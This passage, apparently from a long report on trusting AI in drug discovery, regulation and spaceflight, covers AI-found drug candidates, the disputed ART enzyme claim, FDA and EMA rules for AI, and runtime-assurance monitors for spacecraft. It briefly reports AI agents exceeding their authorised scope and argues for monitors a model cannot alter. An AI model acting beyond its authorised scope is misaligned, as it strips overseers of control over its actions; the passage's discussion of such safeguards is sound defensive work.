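| Placebo | 17 | −20.3 ml | −116.1 to 75.6 ml |
| Rentosertib, 60 mg once a day | 18 | +98.4 ml | 10.9 to 185.9 ml |

The difference is 119 millilitres. A rough calculation from the two intervals gives a 95% range from just below zero to about 250, so the trial does not rule out that the drug has no effect. The 60-milligram group also had the best result of three groups, which makes a lucky result more likely. The trial justifies a larger one, but it is evidence of only one promising proposal from the software.

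Insilico is testing a second candidate in patients. The trade publication that carried Buntz's article has since reported that the company's TEAD inhibitor, a cancer drug, shrank tumours in 4 of 22 people with mesothelioma, and that a randomised trial should follow in 2027. That is 18%, with a 95% confidence interval from 5% to 40%.

Early signals like these can disappear, so rentosertib alone is not enough to judge the field by. Recursion, another company that searches for drugs with machine learning, tested REC-994 in 62 patients with a disorder of the brain's blood vessels. Brain scans showed an encouraging trend, but longer follow-up did not confirm it, and the company dropped the drug in May 2025.

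In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues (2024) tried to count all such drugs. They found that 21 of 24 molecules had succeeded in Phase 1 and 4 of 10 in Phase 2. The Phase 1 result suggests that these methods produce molecules that people can tolerate. With only 10 molecules in Phase 2, the true success rate there could be anywhere from 12% to 74%, a range that includes the industry's rate of 28%. Most of these molecules date from before today's LLMs, so we can learn almost nothing from the count about drugs that an LLM proposes.

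### Anthropic's enzyme and the Copenhagen objection

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery in basic biology that did come from an LLM. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system* (2026) credits the result to Claude agents working "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The scientists had asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

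About 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search. *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that they examined more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 and narrowed those to 20, with a detailed report on each. One agent noticed that the DNA beside one enzyme contained a long series of evenly spaced repeats. This pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

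The system, called ART, occurs in large viruses that infect bacteria. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe repeats about 200 DNA letters long and a partner gene next to them. Their laboratory experiments showed that an infecting virus copies the repeats into separate pieces of RNA, but the researchers do not know what the system does.

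The announcement combined several claims that need different kinds of evidence. Anybody with the DNA sequence can count the repeats, so confirming that they exist is a calculation task in the sense used here. The experiments with infected bacteria support the claim that the repeats are active. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company suspected a new gene-editing mechanism, but there is no direct evidence for that yet. Scripps News quotes Aaron Engelhart, a geneticist at the University of Minnesota, who called the preliminary results very interesting but said they did not demonstrate gene editing.

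The claim of novelty is disputed. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points to a 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* that had already described the enzyme and a neighbouring stretch of DNA that codes for no protein. Anthropic's contribution was to recognise the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and the partner gene.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently completed his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work contains essentially the same finding. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre says he put drafts of his dissertation and analyses into a private account, according to Scripps News. He suggests that either information about the work reached the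 model in training or people guided the search more than the word "autonomous" implies. He considers the second explanation more plausible and says he cannot show that Anthropic took anything.

Mestre's objection casts doubt on how much credit the model deserves, not on whether the repeats are real. If the two groups worked independently, his result is a welcome replication. But if the model had seen the answer in training, its success would be little evidence of how it would do in the next search. Anthropic could help settle this by repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre first uploaded his work, and by publishing every instruction its scientists gave.

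The amount of human guidance also matters for delegation. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin notes that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. A company without such people might give the same agents a worse question or pick the wrong report from the 20. Even if ART turns out to be important, one success on a shortlist of 20 would be a hit rate of 5%, which is excellent for a search of 200,000 enzymes but far too low for anyone to act on the other 19 without testing them.

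### A standard for discovery claims

In all these cases, outsiders learn about the proposals that succeeded and rarely about the rest. In a better test, the model's operators would give an independent body a dated list of predictions before anyone knows the answers, along with the model version, the instructions and the result that would count as a success. The answers should come from experiments done after the model's training ended, which would avoid a dispute like the one over ART.

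For molecules, such a test could be a contest in which the model, a team of chemists and a simple program that picks molecules resembling known drugs each choose from the same library. A random draw would supply a fourth list. The simple program is needed because a model that only matches it adds expense but no skill. The lists would also have to be long, because if 7% of the model's choices and 3% of the chemists' are active, a contest with 100 molecules each would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. To detect it four times out of five, each side would need about 460.

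The laboratory should receive the molecules in coded containers, so that nobody who runs or reads the test knows who or what chose each molecule. Including some molecules already known to be active or inactive would let the laboratory measure the test's errors. A fixed program written before the results arrive, rather than the model that made the predictions, should analyze them. Every prediction has to count, including those about molecules that nobody managed to make, because otherwise a model could improve its score by proposing impossible ones.

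A second laboratory should then repeat the successful experiments with its own cells and a fresh batch of each substance, since an impurity can make a useless molecule look active. Buntz cites a 2016 *Nature* survey in which over 70% of scientists said they had failed to reproduce another scientist's experiment.

A contest of this kind takes months and can establish a hit rate in cells, but it cannot be repeated hundreds of times in patients. To test claims about patients, companies would have to register every programme when it starts and record which model chose the target and which designed the molecule. It would then take most of a decade to collect enough Phase 2 results for a useful comparison with the industry's usual success rate of 28%.

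Laboratories do not need to wait that long to use the models. One that can run 538 quick tests can let a model choose the molecules now, because a false lead wastes only materials and time. Letting the model end a line of research is riskier, since nobody will test what it rejects. A laboratory should first plant known active molecules among the candidates and measure how many the model rejects. The decision to give a molecule to a person should rest on experiments that other people have designed and analysed, and should not take the model's record into account.

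## Doses, trials and manufacturing: what drug regulators accept

A laboratory can let a model choose which molecules to test because later experiments will expose most of the false leads. Fewer tests remain as a result gets closer to patients. If a model helps set the dose for a trial, a wrong dose will first show up in its effects on the participants. If it writes the specification for a production line, an error can affect every batch, and the people who take the medicine have no way of noticing it.

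Drug regulators put the burden of proof on the company. A chemist may test a molecule on a hunch, but a company must show why the dose is reasonable before giving the molecule to people, and a manufacturer must show that its process works before selling the product. These requirements are the same whether a person or a model proposed the dose or the process.

### The FDA's seven steps

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on how companies can justify relying on AI, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). It covers models whose output supports a decision about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. (Since autumn 2026, under a presidential order, the FDA has written "Super Intelligence" where it used to write "artificial intelligence". Only the name has changed, and "AI" remains the more familiar term.)

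The FDA recommends seven steps.

1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the context of use, including what the model does and what other evidence the company will use.
3. Assess the risk that the model's output leads to a wrong decision and causes harm.
4. Plan how to establish that the output is credible enough for that risk.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
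7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

The FDA based the draft partly on its experience since 2016 with more than 500 submissions that had AI components. It adapted the ideas behind the first three steps from an engineering standard for physics-based models of medical devices. These steps suit an LLM well enough, because they concern the decision more than the technology. The fourth step is harder to apply, as the worked case below shows.

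The guidance excludes drug discovery. A company can use any model to propose a target or a molecule, since regulators will judge the drug on the experiments that follow. But the guidance applies if the company uses a model's output as evidence of safety, for example by offering a prediction of toxicity in place of an animal study. The FDA also excludes office work such as drafting a submission, as long as it does not affect patients, drug quality or the reliability of a study.

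### How influence and consequence combine

In the third step, the company separately rates the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision, and a higher rating on either raises the risk. Influence is the weight of the model's output relative to the other evidence. Consequence is how serious the outcome of a wrong decision would be, taking into account how likely that outcome is.

The FDA rates the consequence of a wrong decision without regard to how the company uses the model, because a wrong dose is equally dangerous whether it came from a model or a person. To lower the risk rating for the same decision, a company therefore has to reduce the model's influence, usually by adding other evidence.

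One of the FDA's two hypothetical examples concerns a drug that can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who could go home. The decision would rest on the model's output alone, so the model's influence is high. The consequence of a wrong decision is also high, because a participant could have the reaction far from help.

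An overall accuracy figure would hide this danger. Suppose 10 of 500 participants will have the reaction, and the model sends 400 people home, including one of the ten. The model is right about 399 of those 400 people, or 99.75%, but one person will have the reaction at home, whereas under the old rule all ten would have been in hospital.

In the other example, an AI system inspects photographs of vials to see whether each contains the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to a medication error, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume in a sample from every batch. The FDA therefore considers the model's influence low and the overall risk medium.

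The sample protects patients better against some kinds of error than others. Suppose the manufacturer measures 20 vials per batch, and the AI system misses every underfilled vial.

| Share of vials underfilled | Chance that the sample contains at least one |
|---|---|
| 50% | Over 99.99% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 0.1% | 2% |

Testing the sample will reveal a badly adjusted filling machine, but it will almost never detect an occasional bad vial. The manufacturer still depends on the AI system to catch those, so the system's influence is not really low. A company that claims other evidence reduces a model's influence should state which of the model's errors that evidence would reveal.

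### A worked case: extracting the data behind a dose

Suppose a company is planning a Phase 2 trial of a drug that others have already tested for a different disease. It has 60 trial reports, each covering four groups of patients on different doses. An LLM records each group's daily dose and the share of patients who had liver injury. A conventional program then fits a line through the data, and the company chooses the dose at which it expects 5% of patients to have liver injury, the highest rate it will accept for a severe disease.

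In the first step, the question is which dose the Phase 2 participants should receive. In the second, the company should describe the context of use, in which the LLM extracts doses and injury rates from the 60 reports and a separate program calculates the dose. It should also state whether anything else will inform the choice of dose, such as blood measurements from its own Phase 1 trial.

In the third step, the consequence is high because too large a dose could injure participants. The LLM's influence is also high if the data it extracts alone determine the dose, even though it never proposes one. Its influence would be lower if the company's own trial gave an independent limit on the dose.

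Four dose groups are enough to show how an extraction error affects the result. In this invented example, the true daily doses are 10, 20, 40 and 80 milligrams, and the shares of patients with liver injury are 2%, 4%, 8% and 16%. The program fits a straight line from zero by the usual method of least squares, which gives

chosen dose = 5% × sum of (dose²) / sum of (dose × injury rate)

With the correct data, the answer is 25 milligrams. Suppose a report describes "80 mg a day in two doses", and the LLM records 80 milligrams twice a day, or 160 milligrams a day.

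| What the LLM records | Dose that the program chooses | True injury rate at that dose |
|---|---|---|
| All four doses correctly | 25 mg | 5% |
| The lowest dose doubled | 25.6 mg | 5.1% |
| The highest dose doubled | 46.5 mg | 9.3% |
| All four doses doubled | 50 mg | 10% |

Misreading the lowest dose as twice its value hardly matters, but the same mistake with the highest dose nearly doubles the risk. In a trial of 300 people, about 28 would have liver injury instead of 15. The LLM extracts 75% of the values correctly in both cases, so this percentage is a poor measure of whether the dose is safe. The company should also measure how far the errors move the chosen dose.

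The company can do a simple check by leaving out one group at a time and repeating the calculation. If only the highest dose is wrong, leaving it out lowers the answer from 46.5 to 25 milligrams, and someone can then go back to that report. Real data are noisier, so the check would also flag some correct values. If the LLM has doubled every dose, the answer stays at 50 milligrams whichever group the company leaves out. Only a comparison with the original reports, or with a dose that doctors already use, would reveal that mistake.

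### Testing the extraction

The fourth step is to plan the evidence. The FDA asks companies to describe a model's structure, its training and, if they started from a pre-trained model, the data behind it. A company that rents an LLM usually can't do this, because developers publish little about their training data. The FDA asks for these details only "as applicable" and may want fewer of them for a low-risk model, but it may ask for all of them for a high-risk one. A good test of the LLM's performance can partly make up for missing details, but the company should agree this with the FDA before the work starts.

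Because published reports may have been in the LLM's training text, unpublished study reports make a better test, provided they have the same kinds of tables, scans and footnotes as the reports the LLM will process in actual use. The FDA also wants confidence intervals for all performance figures. If people will correct the LLM's output, the FDA wants the company to test the people and the model together.

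The people who prepare the reference answers also make mistakes when they copy data. If they get 2% of entries wrong and the LLM gets 1% wrong, mostly on different entries, the two will disagree on about 3%. A company that treats the people's answers as correct will then put the LLM's error rate at about 3%, three times its true value. A third person should check every disputed entry against the report, along with a random sample of the agreed ones.

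Error rates from other people's studies can't replace this test, because those rates depend on the model version, the documents and the definition of an error. A study that counts a missing footnote the same as a doubled dose would be little help in choosing a dose.

Suppose the company's own test finds that the LLM gets 1% of doses wrong. With 240 dose groups, it will get 2.4 doses wrong on average, and the chance of at least one error is 91% if the errors are independent. If the company accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance that any wrong dose gets through, its check can miss at most about 1 error in 2,400. To show that with 95% confidence, the company would have to test the check on about 7,200 wrong doses, and the check would have to catch them all.

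Few companies would do that for a single trial. Under the seventh step, a company whose evidence is inadequate can instead add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously or add training data, introduce controls, change the method, or give up on this use of the model. The easiest remedy here is to have two people independently read the 24 highest doses from the original reports. These values affect the result most, so checking them by hand removes much of the danger with a tenth of the work of checking every dose.

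Extraction has an advantage over many other uses because the LLM runs only once, and people can check, correct and lock the resulting table before anyone calculates a dose. After that, it doesn't matter whether the LLM would produce the same table again. But on a production line, new results keep arriving, and the manufacturer has to know that the system still works. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers continue to monitor the model and plan in advance when to retest it.

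### A draft guidance and a delayed pilot

In June 2026, the FDA still listed the guidance as a draft "not for implementation", and it appears not to have published a final version by the autumn. Even a final version would only contain recommendations, so companies could use another approach that satisfied the law.

In April 2026 the FDA also asked for comments on a proposed pilot programme to try out AI in early trials, covering Phase 1 and early Phase 2 (*AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information*, 2026). According to Hall Render's *FDA Issues RFI on AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program* (2026), AI might help to select patients, choose doses, monitor safety and decide sooner whether to continue.

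The FDA asked how to judge the pilot. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government, lists possible measures that include the speed of trials, the quality of decisions and the safety of participants. These measures can conflict. A model that recommends stopping the trial of every doubtful drug will shorten trials but also end the testing of some drugs that would have worked, and nobody will learn which. To measure decision quality, the FDA would have to let some trials continue after the model recommends stopping them.

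In late May the FDA extended the comment period to 29 June, and the pilot was due to begin in the summer, according to GMP Platform (2026), a Japanese site about drug manufacturing. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials* reports that companies and academics asked for clearer objectives, specific metrics and a governance structure.

Several of the people behind the FDA's AI plans left, including the commissioner, Marty Makary, and the chief AI officer, Jeremy Walsh (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). The acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, said that AI remained a top priority. But Tala Fakhouri, whom the FDA had listed as a contact for the draft guidance, said it was unclear who now led the agency-wide AI work.

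The AI pilot does not seem to have started by the autumn, and it is easy to confuse with other programmes for early trials. On 15 September the FDA opened a pilot to speed up applications to begin human trials. Two earlier trials, with AstraZeneca and Amgen, send results to the regulator as they occur, according to RAPS's *FDA announces efforts to advance real-time clinical trials*. Getting data sooner may help reviewers catch a dangerous dose, but it does not show whether a model chose the dose well.

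Another federal agency, ARPA-H, has since gone further. Hogan Lovells Cadwalader's *ARPA-H To Expedite Clinical Trials With SURPASS And Other AI Related Programs* (2026) describes the agency's SURPASS programme, which aims to simulate trials before they start and reduce the need for large control groups. With smaller control groups, a trial's conclusion would depend more on the simulations, so by the FDA's reasoning the simulations would need stronger evidence behind them. SURPASS has no results yet, because proposals were due only at the end of November.

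### A manufacturer that relied on AI

Manufacturers must already follow binding rules, whatever happens to the draft guidance. In an April 2026 warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the FDA applied these rules to the use of AI. The company made homeopathic drugs in Michigan, including products for shingles and genital herpes. It had used AI agents to write its drug specifications, procedures and production records without adequately reviewing them.

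Inspectors found that the company had never carried out process validation, which means showing that a manufacturing process reliably yields a product of the required quality. The law requires this before a company distributes a drug. The company replied that it had not known about this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it.

This error was the omission of an essential step, which a reader can easily overlook because every sentence in the procedures could still have been correct. To catch such an error, a reviewer has to check the documents against a list of what the regulations require. In its letter, the FDA requires an authorised person from the company's quality unit to review and clear anything an AI agent produces, but that would help only if the reviewer knew about process validation.

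The letter is weak evidence about how often LLMs make such mistakes. The FDA does not name the AI product or describe what the company asked it. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released drugs without testing them for microbes, so a careful manufacturer would probably have caught the omission. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) reports that this was only the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI.

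The letter shows that the burden of proof is on the manufacturer. Under US law, a drug counts as adulterated if the manufacturer's methods do not conform to GMP, so the FDA did not have to show that any bottle was contaminated or had harmed anyone. A company that can't explain why its specification is right is therefore already in trouble, even if the LLM wrote a good one.

### Europe's draft rule against LLMs

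In January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) jointly issued ten principles for good AI practice in drug development. They are shorter and more general than the FDA's draft guidance, but both call for a clear context of use and evidence in proportion to risk. The principles add that people from several disciplines should be involved throughout, and that users and patients should get plain information about a model's performance and limits. They give companies a common vocabulary for both markets but do not settle whether an LLM may make a particular decision.

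European regulators had proposed a much firmer rule for factories in July 2025, in a draft of Annex 22, an addition on AI to the EU's good manufacturing practice rules. According to EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, a page about a later workshop, the draft advised against using generative AI or LLMs in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patients, product quality or data integrity.

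The draft requires a model to be frozen, so that it does not keep learning during use, and to give identical outputs for identical inputs. LLMs often lack these properties. As in the rest of GMP, the reasoning is that a manufacturer validates a process once and then keeps it the same, because the validation applies only to the process that was tested. If a system changes by itself or answers differently each time, the manufacturer can't be sure that earlier tests still apply.

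The case for frozen models is strong, but LLMs can be frozen too. A manufacturer that runs an openly available model on its own computers can keep the same version for years. If it rents a model instead, it depends on the provider not to change it.

### Whether identical outputs are evidence of correct ones

Identical outputs are weak evidence that a system is accurate. The program behind the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter would have used the wrong unit every time it ran. A manufacturer could make an LLM repeat itself by storing each answer and returning it whenever the same question came up, but this would not make the answers any more accurate.

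On a production line, a model may rarely receive the same input twice, because a camera never takes exactly the same photograph of two vials. The important test is whether small differences in lighting or position change the model's result. A model can fail this test even if it always gives the same answer for the same photograph.

A model's repeatability also doesn't affect how many test cases are needed to support a claim about its error rate. A perfect score on 3,000 different photographs supports an upper limit of about 0.1%, whether or not the model would give the same answers again.

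A less repeatable model can sometimes be safer, because variation between runs can expose errors. Suppose one model misjudges 2% of vials and always gives the same answer for the same vial. Running it three times reveals none of its errors. Suppose another model has an independent 2% chance of error each time it judges a vial. A majority vote of three runs would be wrong only 0.12% of the time, and the runs would disagree on about 6% of vials, which a person could then inspect. In practice, many LLM errors recur from run to run, so the benefit would be smaller.

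Repeatability lets investigators rerun the system after a patient complains about a bad vial and see what it did. It also lets engineers check that a repair worked. If the system receives only a few hundred possible inputs, such as codes from a fixed list, the manufacturer can test them all and rely on the answers afterwards. These benefits justify choosing a repeatable system over an unrepeatable one that is equally accurate, but not over one that is more accurate.

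### The case for judging by risk

The EMA reports that responses to its 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing LLMs in drug manufacturing. Instead of applying a general rule, regulators could judge each use by its risk, as the FDA does, including any safeguards around the model. Suppose an LLM sorts records of production faults into "serious" and "minor" and gets 1% wrong, and an independent check misses 1% of those errors. One record in 10,000 then has an undetected error. A repeatable model that gets 0.1% wrong and has no check leaves ten times as many undetected errors. The draft rule would exclude the LLM, even though the LLM with the check is safer than the repeatable model without one.

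This argument depends on knowing the check's miss rate. To support the figure of 1% in the example, a manufacturer would need to show that the check caught all of about 300 real LLM errors. Without such evidence, "judging by risk" could come to mean that a company describes its safeguards and assumes they work. A ban on LLMs is crude, but inspectors can enforce it without assessing every company's statistics, which is an advantage where a wrong decision could affect thousands of patients.

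The argument for judging by risk has led EMA to reconsider. It invited experts to a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. They presented evidence on the first day, and the group drafting Annex 22 reviewed it in private on the second. Much of the discussion was to be about guardrails, which are controls that block or flag a model's bad outputs.

Before the workshop, EMA sent out questions about weak points in the case for LLMs. It asked how reliably guardrails catch invented data, what evidence would justify relying on them, and whether they would still work after a model update. It also asked whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough. At the time of the workshop, EMA had not decided what to change, and the draft was not final.

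The FDA's device centre is asking similar questions about medical devices that use generative AI. According to the law firm Mintz's newsletter *FDA In Flux* (2026), an August 2026 discussion paper grades risk by how independently the device acts and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output. The centre doubts that anyone can test every possible input, so it is considering an approach closer to how doctors qualify, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by a trial in realistic conditions.

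The centre may also accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable for errors that show up quickly and do little harm, but not for a wrong dose that damages the liver over several months, because many patients could take it before anyone noticed the pattern.

Manufacturers can benefit from LLMs before the dispute is settled. As with trajectory software, an LLM can write a conventional program, which engineers then test, freeze and validate before using it to inspect vials. The finished program gives identical outputs for identical inputs, and the LLM has no part in daily decisions. The manufacturer still has to show that the outputs are correct.

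## Running a model where nobody can step in

A manufacturer that doubts a batch of medicine can hold it back until someone has investigated, but a spacecraft approaching a station keeps moving while its controllers work out what is wrong, and they may understand the problem too late to correct it. Before letting a model make decisions during an approach, the operator has to decide how much authority to give it and what will stop a bad decision.

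### Four stages of authority

An operator can give a model authority in stages, so that mistakes are cheap at first and each stage produces evidence for the next.

| Stage | What happens to the model's output | Evidence needed to start this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Running alongside | Software records it, and the existing method stays in charge | The model passed its tests before release |
| Advising | A person or a proven program decides whether to use it | The model did as well on live inputs as in the tests |
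| Acting within fixed limits | The system carries it out unless a monitor rejects it | The monitor and the fallback work, and the monitor catches the errors that people used to catch |
| Acting alone | The system carries it out with no independent limit | The model's own error rate fits the whole error budget |

Running the model alongside the existing method is safe, but the evidence builds up slowly. If the model plans ten manoeuvres a week, it takes 30 weeks without an error to show with 95% confidence that at most 1% of its plans are dangerous, and nearly six years to show that at most 0.1% are. The evidence is also incomplete, because the existing method flies the spacecraft and the model is tested only in situations that method leads to. The model's own plans might lead to different ones.

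During the advising stage, the operator can see how many errors people catch. Perseverance's AI-planned drives were at this stage, since engineers checked the commands before sending them. Suppose 10 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong and the reviewers catch nine of them. If the operator then removes the reviewers, undetected errors will rise from one to ten unless the monitor catches the same nine. The operator can check this beforehand by running those nine recommendations through the monitor.

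Few uses justify letting a model act alone. It may be reasonable for labelling photographs, where a mistake does little harm, but it is hard to justify for firing an engine near a space station.

### How runtime assurance works

Aerospace engineers use a technique called runtime assurance to keep a system within fixed limits. A monitor checks each action the main controller proposes. If the action would cause the system to violate a limit, the monitor changes it or hands over to a simpler backup controller.

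*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a case from May 2016 in which the main controller was a person. A student pilot fainted while turning an F-16 fighter at almost nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while an instructor in another aircraft called three times for the student to recover. At about the third call, the fighter's automatic system calculated that a crash was imminent, levelled the wings and pulled up. It recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

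The monitor has to intervene early, because a vehicle can be within its limits and already unable to stay there. If a spacecraft can brake at a metres per second squared and is d metres from a forbidden zone, its highest safe speed is

v = √(2 × a × d)

A spacecraft 50 metres outside the zone that can brake at 0.01 metres per second squared can stop in time only if it is approaching at 1 metre per second or less. At 1.2 metres per second it needs 72 metres to stop, so it will enter the zone even if it brakes immediately.

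Engineers do not need to verify the monitor again when the model changes, because the monitor does not depend on how the main controller chooses an action. Hobbs and colleagues add that engineers still need some reason to trust the main controller. They also advise against runtime assurance where a simple controller could do the whole job, because the monitor adds cost and more parts that can fail. Likewise, if conventional software can plan the approach, the mission may need neither the language model nor the monitor.

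In 2026, AI agents exceeded their authorised scope in several incidents, so the limits on a model's actions must hold even when it doesn't follow instructions. The monitor should run on a computer that the model cannot alter, and the engines should accept commands only from the monitor. The European satellite OPS-SAT, which flew until 2024, had a similar separation. Experimenters ran their software on its payload computer, while the rest of the satellite monitored that computer and could take back control at any time.

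### A spacecraft approaching a station

Suppose a spacecraft waits 500 metres behind a station, on the same 90-minute orbit. A model has to bring it to a second waiting point, 250 metres behind the station, and nothing may come within 100 metres of the station. For every burn the model proposes, a monitor calculates where the spacecraft would drift if its engine never fired again after that burn. The monitor rejects the burn if that path comes within the 100-metre limit.

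The monitor tests a property that Chan and Mitra (2017) call "passive safety" in *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission*. They used verification software to confirm that a simulated rendezvous had this property from a range of starting positions.

The monitor can use the standard equations for motion near a target in a circular orbit. With the engine off after the burn, they give

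height = (v_up / n) × sin(nt) + (2 × v_fwd / n) × (1 − cos(nt))

position = −500 − (2 × v_up / n) × (1 − cos(nt)) + (v_fwd / n) × (4 × sin(nt) − 3nt)

Height is in metres above the station's orbit, and position is in metres along it, with negative positions behind the station. The burn changes the spacecraft's velocity by v_up away from the Earth and by v_fwd in the direction of flight. t is the time in seconds since the burn, and n is 2π divided by the orbital period of 5,400 seconds.

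After one full orbit, the terms with sines and cosines return to their starting values, and the spacecraft has moved by −3 × 5,400 × v_fwd. It must brake to move forward, because braking drops it into a lower and faster orbit. Braking by 15.4 millimetres per second carries it forward 250 metres per orbit. A burn of 72.7 millimetres per second towards the Earth takes it to the same point in half an orbit.

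| | Braking | Burn towards the Earth |
|---|---|---|
| First burn | 15.4 mm/s | 72.7 mm/s |
| Time to reach the second waiting point | 90 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Path if the engine then fails | On towards the station, entering the zone 141 minutes after the burn | Back to 500 metres, then the same loop again |
| Monitor's decision | Reject | Accept |

Stopping at the waiting point takes a second burn as large as the first, so the safe route needs 4.7 times as much delta-v as the dangerous one. An optimiser that only minimises fuel use would therefore select the dangerous route.

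The monitor also has to predict the path far enough ahead. If it followed the braking path for only one orbit, it would accept the burn, because the spacecraft stays more than 240 metres from the station during that orbit. Repeating the check during the flight would reveal the danger after 51 minutes, but avoiding it would then require a working engine. In OrbitTAMP, Takubo and colleagues address this by testing one orbit of drift from every planned time step before the flight. *Passively Safe Convex Guidance for Cislunar Rendezvous and Proximity Operations* (2026) checks 48 hours ahead for the CAPSTONE 02 spacecraft near the Moon. It requires the whole region that contains the spacecraft with 99% confidence to stay outside the zone.

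The longer horizon is necessary because small errors add up with each loop. If the burn towards the Earth points one degree off, so that it also slows the spacecraft slightly, each loop ends about 21 metres closer to the station. The spacecraft would enter the zone after about 11 hours, so the path is safe only if someone can restore control before then.

This monitor misses some errors. If an engine fails to shut down, the spacecraft will not follow an unpowered path, so the engine needs a separate cut-off. If the monitor and the model rely on the same faulty position sensor, the monitor will approve burns meant for the wrong position. The monitor will also accept an approach to the wrong waiting point, as long as the approach is safe.

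### A limit, a fallback and time to switch

Runtime assurance depends on a limit that engineers can write down, a safe fallback, and enough time to switch to it. The limit can be hard to define precisely. *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (2025) lists limits for one spacecraft working near another, including that it must not collide, must slow down as it approaches and must not stray too far. The intent of these limits stayed mostly the same throughout the programme, but their exact mathematical meaning varied with the monitor and the task.

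In the station example, the safest fallback is to do nothing. Under the ideal equations, a spacecraft at rest 500 metres behind the station stays there. A spacecraft already moving around the station can enter an ellipse that repeats every orbit without using fuel, for instance one that reaches 150 metres above and below the station and 300 metres ahead of and behind it. *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking* (2021) uses such ellipses as a backup. As a further fallback, it mentions a mode in which the spacecraft points its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth so that it isn't lost completely.

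A drug given to a patient rarely meets these conditions. Doctors can set a limit on a blood value, but that value may not change until damage has begun, and some harms have no known warning sign. Stopping treatment does not remove the drug already in the body. If the concentration is four times the safe level when treatment stops and halves every 24 hours, it takes two days to fall to that level. In the TGN1412 trial, all six volunteers had received the drug before anyone recognised the danger.

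A pump that delivers a short-acting drug can stop when the patient's blood pressure falls below a set value, if a short interruption is safe. A factory can hold back a batch that fails a measurement. But nothing comparable protects a patient who has already swallowed a pill at a dose the model chose.

### Language models aboard spacecraft

Several language models have run in orbit, mostly in jobs where errors do little harm. *ASTREA* (Mousist, 2025) describes Space Llama, a version of Meta's Llama 3.2 that helps astronauts on the International Space Station find information in technical documents. ScienceAlert's *In a First For Science, A Satellite Has Identified What It's Seeing* reports on NAVI-Orbital, which uses Google's Gemma 3 to describe images aboard the satellite YAM-9. On the ground, it classified 88.2% of 7,960 images correctly, but it had processed only two live images in orbit.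 In October 2026, Google ran its Gemma 4 on a data-centre chip in orbit and received a haiku, according to ETV Bharat's *Google's Space Satellite Runs AI In Orbit For The First Time* (2026). The satellite can power only one such chip at a time, for about 20 minutes per pass.

Mousist's own experiment came closer to giving a language model control. In September 2025, a model with 1.54 billion parameters ran on a computer mounted outside the space station. A separate learned controller slowed or switched off the computer's processor cores to keep them below 57 °C. The language model read summaries of recent performance and adjusted one setting, which determined how much the controller experimented with new actions. Mousist calls these adjustments recommendations, but the controller applied them immediately, so the model was in effect changing the setting itself, within fixed limits.

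The model took between 40 seconds and more than 8 minutes to reply in ground tests. On the station, the computer passes between sunlight and shadow about every 45 minutes.

| Set-up on the station | Average number of times the temperature exceeded the limit | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Controller alone | 66 | 24 |
| With the model, using 15 minutes of data | 82 | 33 |
| With the model, using 90 minutes of data | 22 | 9 |

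With the 15-minute window, some advice was out of date when it arrived. The increase from 66 to 82 is small compared with the spread between runs, so it could be chance. The fall to 22 is more convincing, and Mousist attributes it to matching the window to a full orbit. On the ground, the same arrangement with a 60-minute window had cut violations by 42% over a day. The first set-up in orbit did not repeat that success, which is a good reason to run a model alongside the existing method again in each new environment.

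None of these language models commanded an engine. *Learning in Orbit* (2026) reports a learned model helping to control a spacecraft's orientation, but that model analyses thermal images and does not use language.

### Compact models and larger ones on the ground

The best models do not fit on a spacecraft's computer. Even the compact models in OrbitTAMP need about 10 gigabytes of memory, 40 times the 256 megabytes on Perseverance's main computer. Some newer flight computers have enough memory for these compact models, including the 16-gigabyte one Mousist used.

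Takubo and colleagues compared two compact models with GPT-5.6 Terra, a large model that would stay on the ground, and with a conventional program that uses fixed language rules. Each had to convert requests for a spacecraft inspection into a structured plan. Each column of the table shows the share of 100 requests that each system converted exactly.

| Method | Requests used to develop it | New requests in the same style | New requests in terse radio style |
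|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 75% | 78% | 70% |
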